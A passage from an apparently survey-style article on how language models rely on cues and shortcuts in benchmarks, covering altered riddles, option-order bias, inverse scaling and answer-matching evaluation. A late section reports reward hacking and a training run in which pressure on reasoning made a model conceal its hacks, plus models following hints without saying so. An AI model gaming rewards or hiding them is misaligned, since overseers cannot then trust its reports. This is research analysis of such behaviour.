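Jang and colleagues also measured how closely responses followed the solution to the original problem instead of the altered one. They split each response into paragraphs and used a text-similarity score to check which solution each paragraph was closer to. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs tended to grow as the reasoning went on.

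Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy on altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

### Whether the model is correcting a misprint

Someone who reads that a cowboy arrived on Sunday, stayed one night and left on Monday, and is then asked "How is this possible?", might well suspect a typing error. It could then be sensible to answer the riddle that the writer probably meant. Some models do this openly. In one of Mukhopadhyay's puzzles, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the solver has to find the probability that two collide. The probability is 0, because the ants all go the same way. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the usual answer, 3/4. That is a reasonable guess, given how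 odd the phrase is.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is statistically rational because riddles in the training data nearly always need one. They reply that, whatever this behavior is called, the models are not checking whether the question needs a trick. That reply is fair for a model that fails to detect a change to the riddle, but not for one that detects the change and treats it as a mistake.

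The retold puzzles from Malek and colleagues don't settle the matter either. They show that models can handle the easy logic and that resemblance to a famous puzzle causes errors. But a model that took changes to the puzzle for misprints and corrected them would show the same pattern, because it would recognize the famous puzzle in the version about chameleons but not in the one about football fans.

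One better approach is to make a change that a writer would be unlikely to make by accident, such as adding "permanently infertile" rather than replacing "Sunday" with "Monday". Another of Jang's puzzles includes a statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving disks between pegs. A model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

A tester can also tell the model that the problem contains no mistakes. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of this hint with Qwen3-32B on their altered mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on the AIME problems, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the MATH problems. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the model treated the alterations as misprints, but most errors remained with the hint. Without extended reasoning or any hint, the model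 scored 43.4% on the AIME problems and 47.1% on the MATH problems, so the difficulty of the altered problems doesn't fully explain the errors.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by rewriting 43 of their open-ended variants to limit the possible answers. For example, they changed the question about the dog to whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This prevents a model from losing credit for a reasonable answer that the key doesn't include, but the model may still assume that "hot" was a mistake for "cold".

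The answers about the lions are harder to explain as corrections of a misprint. They repeated "three days" and stated that this was long enough to kill a lion, whereas a correction would have stated that the writer must have meant three years.

A model that gives the old answer to an altered riddle may have deliberately corrected what looked like a misprint, or it may have just repeated the answer. Either way, it already knew the riddle, so its success on the original may reflect memory more than skill at solving riddles. The objection that the model was correcting a misprint therefore matters less for judging test scores than it seems.

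### Grammar as a cue

A question can also look familiar because of its grammar. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence but means nothing. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a frequent sequence like this a syntactic template. They use this pair to illustrate their concern that a model may link a template with a subject, such as geography, and answer "France" to both.

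To test whether models can learn such links, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples. Each example connected two things, such as Paris and France, by one of 17 relations, such as a place's country or a book's author. Each relation had its own sequence of parts of speech. For countries, the sentence was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that phrases like "is located in" wouldn't give the relation away.

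The models then had to complete sentences with the last word missing. The researchers tested the exact training wording and four changes to it. Three kept the grammar but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The random version for countries was "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". The fourth was a paraphrase with different grammar. They also tested each pair of things in sentences that belonged to another relation. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned models gave the expected word:

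| | Exact | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, own relation's sentences | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 1B, another relation's | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
| 7B, own relation's sentences | 92% | 91% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 7B, another relation's | 51% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 63% |
| 13B, own relation's sentences | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| 13B, another relation's | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

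The models learned to link sentences with relations. With the exact wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a pair appeared in another relation's sentence. Some of the wrong answers fit the sentence's relation instead of the pair's. For Catalonia, the expected word was "Spain", but the 7B model answered "province" in a sentence that belonged to the relation "is a kind of".

It is less clear whether this is a shortcut. Because the wording was vague, only the form of the sentence showed which relation the researchers wanted, so relying on form was the right rule in training. And if a sentence says only that Catalonia has a fundamental association with something, "province" is as good an answer as "Spain". The results on paraphrases also suggest it may not be a shortcut, because misleading grammar evidently did more harm than unfamiliar grammar. The 13B model scored 84% on paraphrases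 of a relation's own sentence, but only 40% on the exact sentence of another relation.

Shaib and colleagues give more weight to the antonym results. The models gave the usual answer at least 90% of the time even when the words were supposed to mean the opposite, which the researchers take as a sign that grammar can override meaning. But their antonym sentence for countries reads "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment roughly means having a connection, so "France" still fits. Even a sentence that did deny a connection would have no single correct ending.

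The clearest test uses nonsense sentences that keep the familiar grammar. The models gave the usual answer to these only 13% to 24% of the time. They did slightly better when the nonsense used another relation's grammar, so the familiar pattern did not help. The controlled experiment therefore doesn't support the statement in Zewe's MIT News article that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, though the example about Paris does.

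The researchers also looked for the effect in finished models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training models. In one task, the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. They first gave each tweet with several standard instructions and separated the instructions that led to a correct label from those that didn't. Then they changed the wording of both groups. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy for the instructions that had originally worked, and the second is accuracy for those that had not:

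| | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% / 48% | 46% / 33% | 15% / 14% | 59% / 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% / 33% | 67% / 22% | 83% / 56% | 50% / 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 44% | 50% / 44% | 25% / 44% | 88% / 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 36% | 50% / 14% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 57% |

Shaib and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures as a sign that models rely on grammar, but the way they formed the groups would produce a gap anyway. If a model labels a tweet correctly with one instruction, it will probably do so again when a few words change to synonyms, and if it fails, it will probably fail again. The samples also seem to be very small, since all of Llama's first figures are multiples of one sixth and all of its second figures are multiples of one ninth. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models that the researchers could confirm had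 trained on the task, and they tested no reasoning models.

Some answers do seem to respond to a familiar question instead of the one asked. GPT-4o mini was given a positive tweet and asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", with the three labels to choose from. It answered "positive". It may have been responding to grammar that resembles the usual instruction, but a tweet and three labels would be enough to suggest the usual task of identifying sentiment in almost any wording.

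## Whether larger models and longer reasoning reduce reliance on cues

Many people expect shortcuts to disappear as models get larger, because a model that can work out the answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to pick the longest option. If they are right, larger models should rely less on every kind of cue.

Larger models could also rely on cues more than smaller ones do. Training rewards a model for using anything that helps it predict the next word, including cues that help predict the answer. A larger model might learn cues that a smaller one misses, and it would then lose more accuracy when a tester attaches those cues to wrong answers.

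Larger models might also stop relying on crude cues, such as an option's letter, but still rely on subtle ones, such as a question's resemblance to a famous riddle. They would then choose the same answer however the options are ordered, but still get altered riddles wrong. This prediction is hard to test because any cue that misleads a large model can be called subtle after the fact.

Researchers can best isolate the effect of size by comparing models from one family that trained on the same data, and the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in a single model. Comparing an old small model with a new large one can't show whether size or reasoning reduces reliance on cues, because the new model has usually trained on more text, perhaps including the test itself, and often reasons for longer.

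### Option order from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied option-order bias across an unusually wide range of model sizes in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. Like Zheng and colleagues, they moved every correct MMLU answer to A, then to B, C and D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's accuracy on its best and worst letters. The models either answered directly or were told "Let's think step by step", with or without five demonstrations. None used an extended reasoning mode.

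| | Direct | Direct, with demonstrations | Step by step | Step by step, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
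| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size greatly reduces the bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but the trend among the others is weak. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the range of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek V4 also did worse than Qwen3-8B. Total size may be a poor measure here, because Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

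Writing out reasoning steps made more difference than size for most models. It cut Qwen3-235B's range from 12.1 to 2.7 points and DeepSeek V4's from 8.1 to 1.5. GPT-5.2 was an exception, as its range stayed at 3.6 points without demonstrations and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 with them.

The researchers also tested translated questions, 1,425 per language, with the step-by-step instruction:

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
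|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Differences of a point or two could be noise, since the best of four scores is nearly always a little higher than the worst. But GPT-5.2's scores varied by 20.8 points in Chinese, slightly more than the smallest model's, and Qwen3-32B's varied by 29.5 points in Arabic. A model is the same size in every language, so size can't explain why its scores vary more in some languages than in others. A shortage of training text might explain some of these differences, but probably not why GPT-5.2 did so much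 worse in Chinese than in Arabic.

Li and colleagues also describe models with extended reasoning as almost immune to the bias. This is a strong claim to base on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4, especially as V4 had little bias in that test even without extended reasoning. In Ok and colleagues' tests of later models, reordering the options changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answers no more often than repeating the prompt did, but it still had an effect on GPT-6 Luna.

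A model may also show the bias when it writes questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models place correct answers unevenly among the letters, and that most models favor A in mathematics. Larger models were not reliably less biased. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was slightly less biased than the ordinary version, but DeepSeek's reasoning model was among the more strongly biased models.

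### Two measurement traps

A more accurate model has fewer chances to show a bias. Suppose two models choose A on every question they can't solve. One can solve 60% of the questions and the other can solve 90%. If every correct answer is at A, both score 100%. If every correct answer is at B, they score 60% and 90%. Moving the correct answers therefore changes the first model's score by 40 points and the second's by only 10, although both have the same bias. Higher accuracy also lowers the maximum flip rate for the same reason.

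Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from having learned more of the answers. A tester could check this by giving the larger model harder questions, so that both models are equally accurate. Greater knowledge can't explain the exceptions, though. Qwen3-235B has presumably learned more than Qwen3-8B, yet its direct answers varied more.

The other trap makes small models look better than they are, because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, provide a good example. Their Shortcut Suite tests six cues, mainly in natural language inference. For one of them, they added an obviously true phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. This introduces a negation without changing the correct label. There are three labels, so random guessing scores about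 33%:

| | Original | Negation added | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 31.3 | 60% |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 52.4% | 5.3 | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 37.7% | 4.4 | 50% |

GPT-4 lost seven times as many points as Llama 2 7B, but Llama 2 7B started only about 9 points above guessing and lost half of that margin. The last column is also an imperfect measure, because a cue can push a model below chance, as Tang and colleagues' planted triggers did. A better measure is how many answers move toward the label that the cue suggests. Here, GPT-4 did predict "contradiction" more often after the researchers added a negation.

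### Whether larger models fall for word overlap

Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they write out their reasoning. Much of their evidence comes from sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues created. One set tests whether models rely on the rule that a premise entails any complete clause inside it. The rule fails for "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", which doesn't entail that the student waited.

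In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on pairs where the rule gives the right answer, and the second is accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one:

| | Direct | Direct, three demonstrations | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% / 25% | 56% / 33% | 63% / 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% / 1% | 92% / 12% | 54% / 42% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% / 35% | 100% / 2% | 72% / 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% / 40% | – | 65% / 69% |
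| Llama 3 70B | 84% / 11% | – | 49% / 72% |
| GPT-4 | 97% / 80% | 94% / 92% | 96% / 94% |

The results with demonstrations fit their conclusion best, because the second figure falls from 33% to 12% to 2% as Llama 2 gets larger. But the 70B model called almost every pair an entailment, and so did ChatGLM3-6B, one of the smallest models in the study. Without demonstrations, the 70B model did best of the three Llama 2 models on the pairs that break the rule. The larger Llama 3 model did worse than the smaller one, but GPT-4 did better than both. These results don't show a general effect of size.

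Answering step by step helped most models with the pairs that break the rule, but part of the gain can come from answering "entailment" less often overall. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 11% to 72% on these pairs but fell from 84% to 49% on the others, so its average across the two kinds of pair rose only from about 48% to 60%.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners among 99 submissions and suggest four causes:

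- **Memory outweighs the prompt.** Asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models tended to choose "fonder".
- **Models imitate common mistakes.** In one logic task, larger models rejected a valid argument that people also often get wrong.
- **An easier task resembles the real one.** Asked what a beagle is *not*, with "dog" and "pigeon" as options, larger models tended to choose "dog".
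- **The demonstrations fit a wrong rule.** In a task about bets like the one Chua and colleagues used, larger models judged a new bet by its outcome.

Some of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell throughout on only four of the eleven tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

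Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation but did not test it. Small models can't do either the real task or the easier one, so their answers are random. Medium-sized models connect "beagle" with "dog" and answer wrongly. Large models also account for the "not". If this is right, the small models never had the ability, so the initial decline doesn't mean that models lose it as they grow.

A reversal doesn't mean the problem is solved. McKenzie and colleagues note that PaLM's larger versions still did worse than its small ones on the quote task and two others that Wei and colleagues counted as reversals. GPT-4 scored 100% on the bets but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the quotes. This fits the idea that scale removes reliance on some cues but not others. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 often gave an answer that relied on a trick when it was tested on the altered riddles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro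 mostly avoided this, so scale doesn't make the error inevitable.

The logic task is weak evidence about reasoning because its correct answer is always "Yes", so a model that gives the same answer every time scores either 100% or 0%. Most small models scored close to 100% and most large ones close to 0%, which could be because small and large models prefer different answers.

Changing the prompt also helped. A single demonstration stopped PaLM's steady decline on all four remaining tasks. When the demonstration also included reasoning, PaLM scored nearly 100% on the logic task at every size. On the quote task, reasoning helped all but the smallest model, though the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

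*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models still do worse than smaller ones on 115 ordinary benchmark problems, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, smaller Llama models scored 48% to 68% and larger ones 41% to 54%. We can learn little from the size of this gap, because the researchers selected the problems on which larger models did worse. Some problems would meet that condition by chance, and a model can also do worse for reasons unrelated to cues.

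### Learning a new rule from examples

Flipped labels provide better evidence that scale helps models learn new patterns. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models demonstrations with every label reversed, so that favorable reviews were labeled "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive". The answer key kept the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%.

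Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed them, and its average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The comparison between the three PaLM sizes is especially useful because they had the same training data. Larger models also did better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar".

A model that follows reversed labels is applying the rule its demonstrations show, so this is not a shortcut. But a model that can learn this rule can probably also learn that an irrelevant word appears with one label. The result therefore supports the idea that scale makes models better at finding cues, though it doesn't show that they favor a cue over the intended rule when both work equally well.

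Training matters as well as size. Versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions did not fall below chance accuracy even when every label was reversed. They learned meaningless labels better but were more likely to keep the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative".

These results seem to conflict with those from another prize task, in which the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models tended to use the usual value instead. The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain the difference. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 16 demonstrations per label, while the π task gave a single instruction. Adding one demonstration to the π task was enough to stop PaLM from doing worse as it got larger.

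### Correlations that larger models do not outgrow

A cue can also come from facts about the world. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, which the researchers varied, and otherwise the attribute was random.

They trained models on half of these people and taught them to answer "I don't know" about people they had not seen. As ρ increased, the models gave that answer less often and became worse at recalling facts about the people they knew. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

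Wang and colleagues describe the resulting errors as immune to scaling, but the largest model in their size comparison was tiny by current standards. They also tested GPT-5 and three other existing models, without comparing sizes, and found that these models tended to be more confident in an answer when Wikipedia often mentioned it together with the subject of the question, even if the answer was wrong.

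Still, size alone probably won't solve this problem. If ρ is 0.9, guessing from the surname is right at least 90% of the time, and no model can recall the birth city of someone who isn't in its training data. A larger model may learn the correlation more accurately, but it also has to learn when to answer "I don't know".

### When longer reasoning strengthens a cue

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reasoned. In one task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant text was Python code, Claude's accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probability statements and improved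 with longer reasoning on the code version.

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They set a reasoning budget for the model, and they also collected five responses to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer, but there was no such drop when the researchers set a budget. The budget results are more convincing because a model may write more when it is already confused, so the drop in longer responses doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the errors.

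Familiar wording caused a separate problem. One prompt describes the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the paradox and tried to solve it instead. Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, especially for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognize. Jang and colleagues also found, using altered puzzles, that reasoning can lead a model back to a familiar solution.

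Longer reasoning can also change which cue a model uses. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it answered directly, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. Qwen3-32B's predictions, by contrast, became more accurate with longer reasoning.

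Such failures also depend on the task. Models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic problems when they reasoned longer, and their accuracy on the prize tasks declined only slightly. Raman and colleagues found another exception to the benefits of reasoning, which is that reasoning models gained more than other models from seeing the answer options.

### Cues that the reasoning does not mention

The tests with black squares showed that a model's reasoning may leave out a cue that affected its answer, so reading the reasoning can't rule out the cue's influence. Li and colleagues instead moved the correct option and compared the answers, so the smaller ranges they found show a real change in how the models answered.

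Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of the cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. In more than half of the cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not know about the hint.

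These figures depend heavily on how researchers count a mention. In *Lie to Me*, Young used two automatic methods and found that models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that influenced them by one method and 82.6% by the other. A mention is also weaker evidence than an admission, because a model can discuss a hint without saying that it changed the answer.

Training can make models less likely to mention the shortcuts they use. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, solutions that earn a high reward in training without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did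 not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common during training. If hacks increased by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would then have mentioned about 80 hacks, down from about 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on its reasoning caused the model to mention them less in the first run. Someone who judged the first run only by the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

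## Designing tests that shortcuts cannot pass

Suppose one model scores 84% on a multiple-choice test and another scores 79%. A reader might conclude that the first model can answer 84% of such questions, that it is better than the second, or that it understands the subject. A cue that helps both models equally inflates both scores but leaves the ranking correct. The ranking is wrong only if the cue raises the first model's score by at least five percentage points more than the second's. The conclusion about understanding is the least secure, because neither the score nor the ranking shows how the model found its answers.

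### How far scores and rankings move

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of nearly every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models. Scores mostly fell on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did better with the original wording, five did about as well and one did worse. The models' rankings barely changed, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

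Memorization of the original wording could explain this drop in scores, but so could faulty paraphrases, and the researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, so their rankings were unlikely to change much. Scores on a leaderboard are usually much closer together.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) found much less stable rankings among 11 models on MMLU, where small format changes moved models by up to eight places. Shuffling the answer options in three subjects moved Yi-6B from third to ninth. Some of that movement is probably noise, since the three subjects have only about 300 questions and six of the models scored between 33% and 38% after the shuffle. But Yi-6B also fell to seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced the option letters with rare symbols or changed the scoring method. Ending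 the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or taking the demonstrations from a different subject, made little difference.

A newer measurement comes from Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*. He gave 12 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 3,679 questions in 26 setups. In 24 of these, the model wrote its answer, and the setups combined six option orders with four prompt formats. In the other two, the model never saw the list of options. The tester computed how probable each option's text was as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as the answer. Four different models came first in at least one setup:

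| Setup | Number of setups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six |
| Digits instead of letters | 6 | Qwen3-14B in all six |
| Instruction to give the letter | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3-14B in two |
| Probability of the option's text | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B in one, Mixtral 8x7B in one |

Gemma typically won by about 180 questions and Qwen by about 100, so those results are not flukes. The other two winners led by one and three questions. Gemma's score ranged from 31% to 89%.

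On average, the models answered 60% of the questions correctly in all six orders, 40% in all four prompt formats and 31% under all three scoring setups (the standard one and the two based on probabilities). Parupudi concludes that testers who fix the order but not the scoring method have controlled the smaller effect. However, scoring by the probability of the text also changes the task, because the model can't compare the options or write out its reasoning. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from answers the grading program could not read, so Gemma's losses with digits may partly reflect how it formatted its answers.

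*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) instead found that the order of the options had the largest effect. Across four models and six datasets, changing the order reduced the average consistency of answers to 0.41, while changing the labels or the format left it at about 0.80. Some of these datasets contain questions about beliefs, which have no right answers, but order also reduced consistency more than format did on the factual questions. A tester therefore can't assume that controlling one detail of the setup is enough.

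Parupudi recommends comparing two models only on questions where each is either right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26. Models next to each other in his ranking were practically tied on these questions. But the method nearly guarantees this result, because two models can differ on such a question only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times, which will rarely happen between models of similar ability. It makes more sense to average both models' scores over the same setups and report how often their order reverses.

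### Answer matching

The most direct way to stop a model from using cues in the options is to hide the options. The difficulty is grading, since a model can express a right answer in many ways. Answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend, handles this with a second model:

1. The tester gives the model the question without the options.
2. The model writes an answer in its own words.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

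For the question about Ana's jar, the reference could be "It cracks". A model that writes "The ice bursts the glass" should get credit, though its answer shares no important word with the reference. The matcher needs no physics to match the two answers, whereas a judge without the reference would have to work out what happens to the jar.

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check whether a formula or number equals the reference. They graded Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and measured how well each method agreed with the program, question by question. Their measure, Scott's π, discounts agreement by chance:

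> π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two methods each mark half of the answers correct, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 63%, π is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grading method on MATH | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Most probable option text, options not listed | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
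| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion, so having the reference answer mattered more than size. The third method put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often gave credit for different questions, so similar total scores don't show that two methods agree on individual questions.

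The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The program and the matcher grade the same written answer against the same reference, while the multiple-choice grade comes from a separate attempt with a different prompt, so a model that is right only some of the time would produce disagreements even without using the options. But random variation should cause errors in both directions, and 85% of the multiple-choice errors gave credit where the free answer was wrong. Lucky guesses and help from the options explain that pattern better.

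For questions with answers in ordinary language, the researchers needed human graders, who marked 800 responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The graders used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each response. Recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that did not see the reference answers did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers. The graders also relied on the reference answers, so this study tests how well matchers compare answers, not whether the references are right.

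The change of method affected rankings as well as scores. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points when the models weren't given the answer options, and the best model tested scored about 60%. Gemma 3 27B dropped noticeably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and Llama 4 Scout did the same on GPQA-Diamond. Several small commercial chat models rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models did better because their makers optimize them for chat. The rankings changed little when the researchers used a different matcher.

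Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. When given options, models tended to solve the problem first, and if their result wasn't listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one. This made their responses longer, which added more to the cost than running the matcher did.

### Where answer matching fails

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. If the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum, the question "Which of these is renewable?" has one answer. Without the options, "wind" is also correct, but it doesn't match the expected answer, "trees". Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough and that had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions and shifted the remainder toward science and mathematics, so scores on the reduced test reflect a different mix of subjects. A benchmark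 maker can avoid some of this loss by writing more specific questions or listing several acceptable answers. Neither helps much with translation or summarizing, where good answers vary too much.

A model might also exploit the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, because a model that does well only with a matcher may be exploiting it.

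Wrong reference answers are a more ordinary problem, and even a perfect matcher can't correct them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, uses GPT-4o to check responses against its reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A model with perfect knowledge of physics would score about 84% on those 99. The reviewers chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere. Such errors also lower scores more when models can't see the answer options, as Ran and colleagues found with atmospheric science problems.

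Hiding the answer options also doesn't stop a model from repeating a memorized solution or following a misleading demonstration. A model that has memorized the answer "It cracks" can write it even if it can't explain why.

### Models that judge pairs of responses

When a task has no reference answer, testers often show a judging model two responses and ask which is better. This is a two-option multiple-choice question, so it is open to option-order bias. If the judge picks the first response in every close comparison, and the tester always puts a new model's responses first, the new model will win all of those comparisons.

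The usual safeguard against order dependence is to ask the judge twice, swapping the responses the second time. If the judge picks a different response after the swap, the tester can count the pair as a tie, though this may leave few pairs with a winner. The model that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs, even after training against order dependence.

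Swapping the order of two responses can't correct a preference for longer ones, because the longer response stays longer in either position. To test for this preference, the tester has to compare responses of equal quality but different lengths. An answer matcher avoids the order problem because it checks one response against a reference instead of choosing between two.

### Repairing multiple-choice questions

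Teachers have dealt with shortcuts for much longer than AI researchers and have written rules for avoiding them. Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker, their tool for checking benchmarks, around 19 such rules. Some prevent giveaways. For example, all the options should fit the question grammatically, since a question ending in "an" rules out any option that starts with a consonant. Others require plausible wrong answers, a single right answer and a clearly stated question. Under these rules, test writers should also avoid "none of the above", although that option can help expose models that pick the least bad answer.

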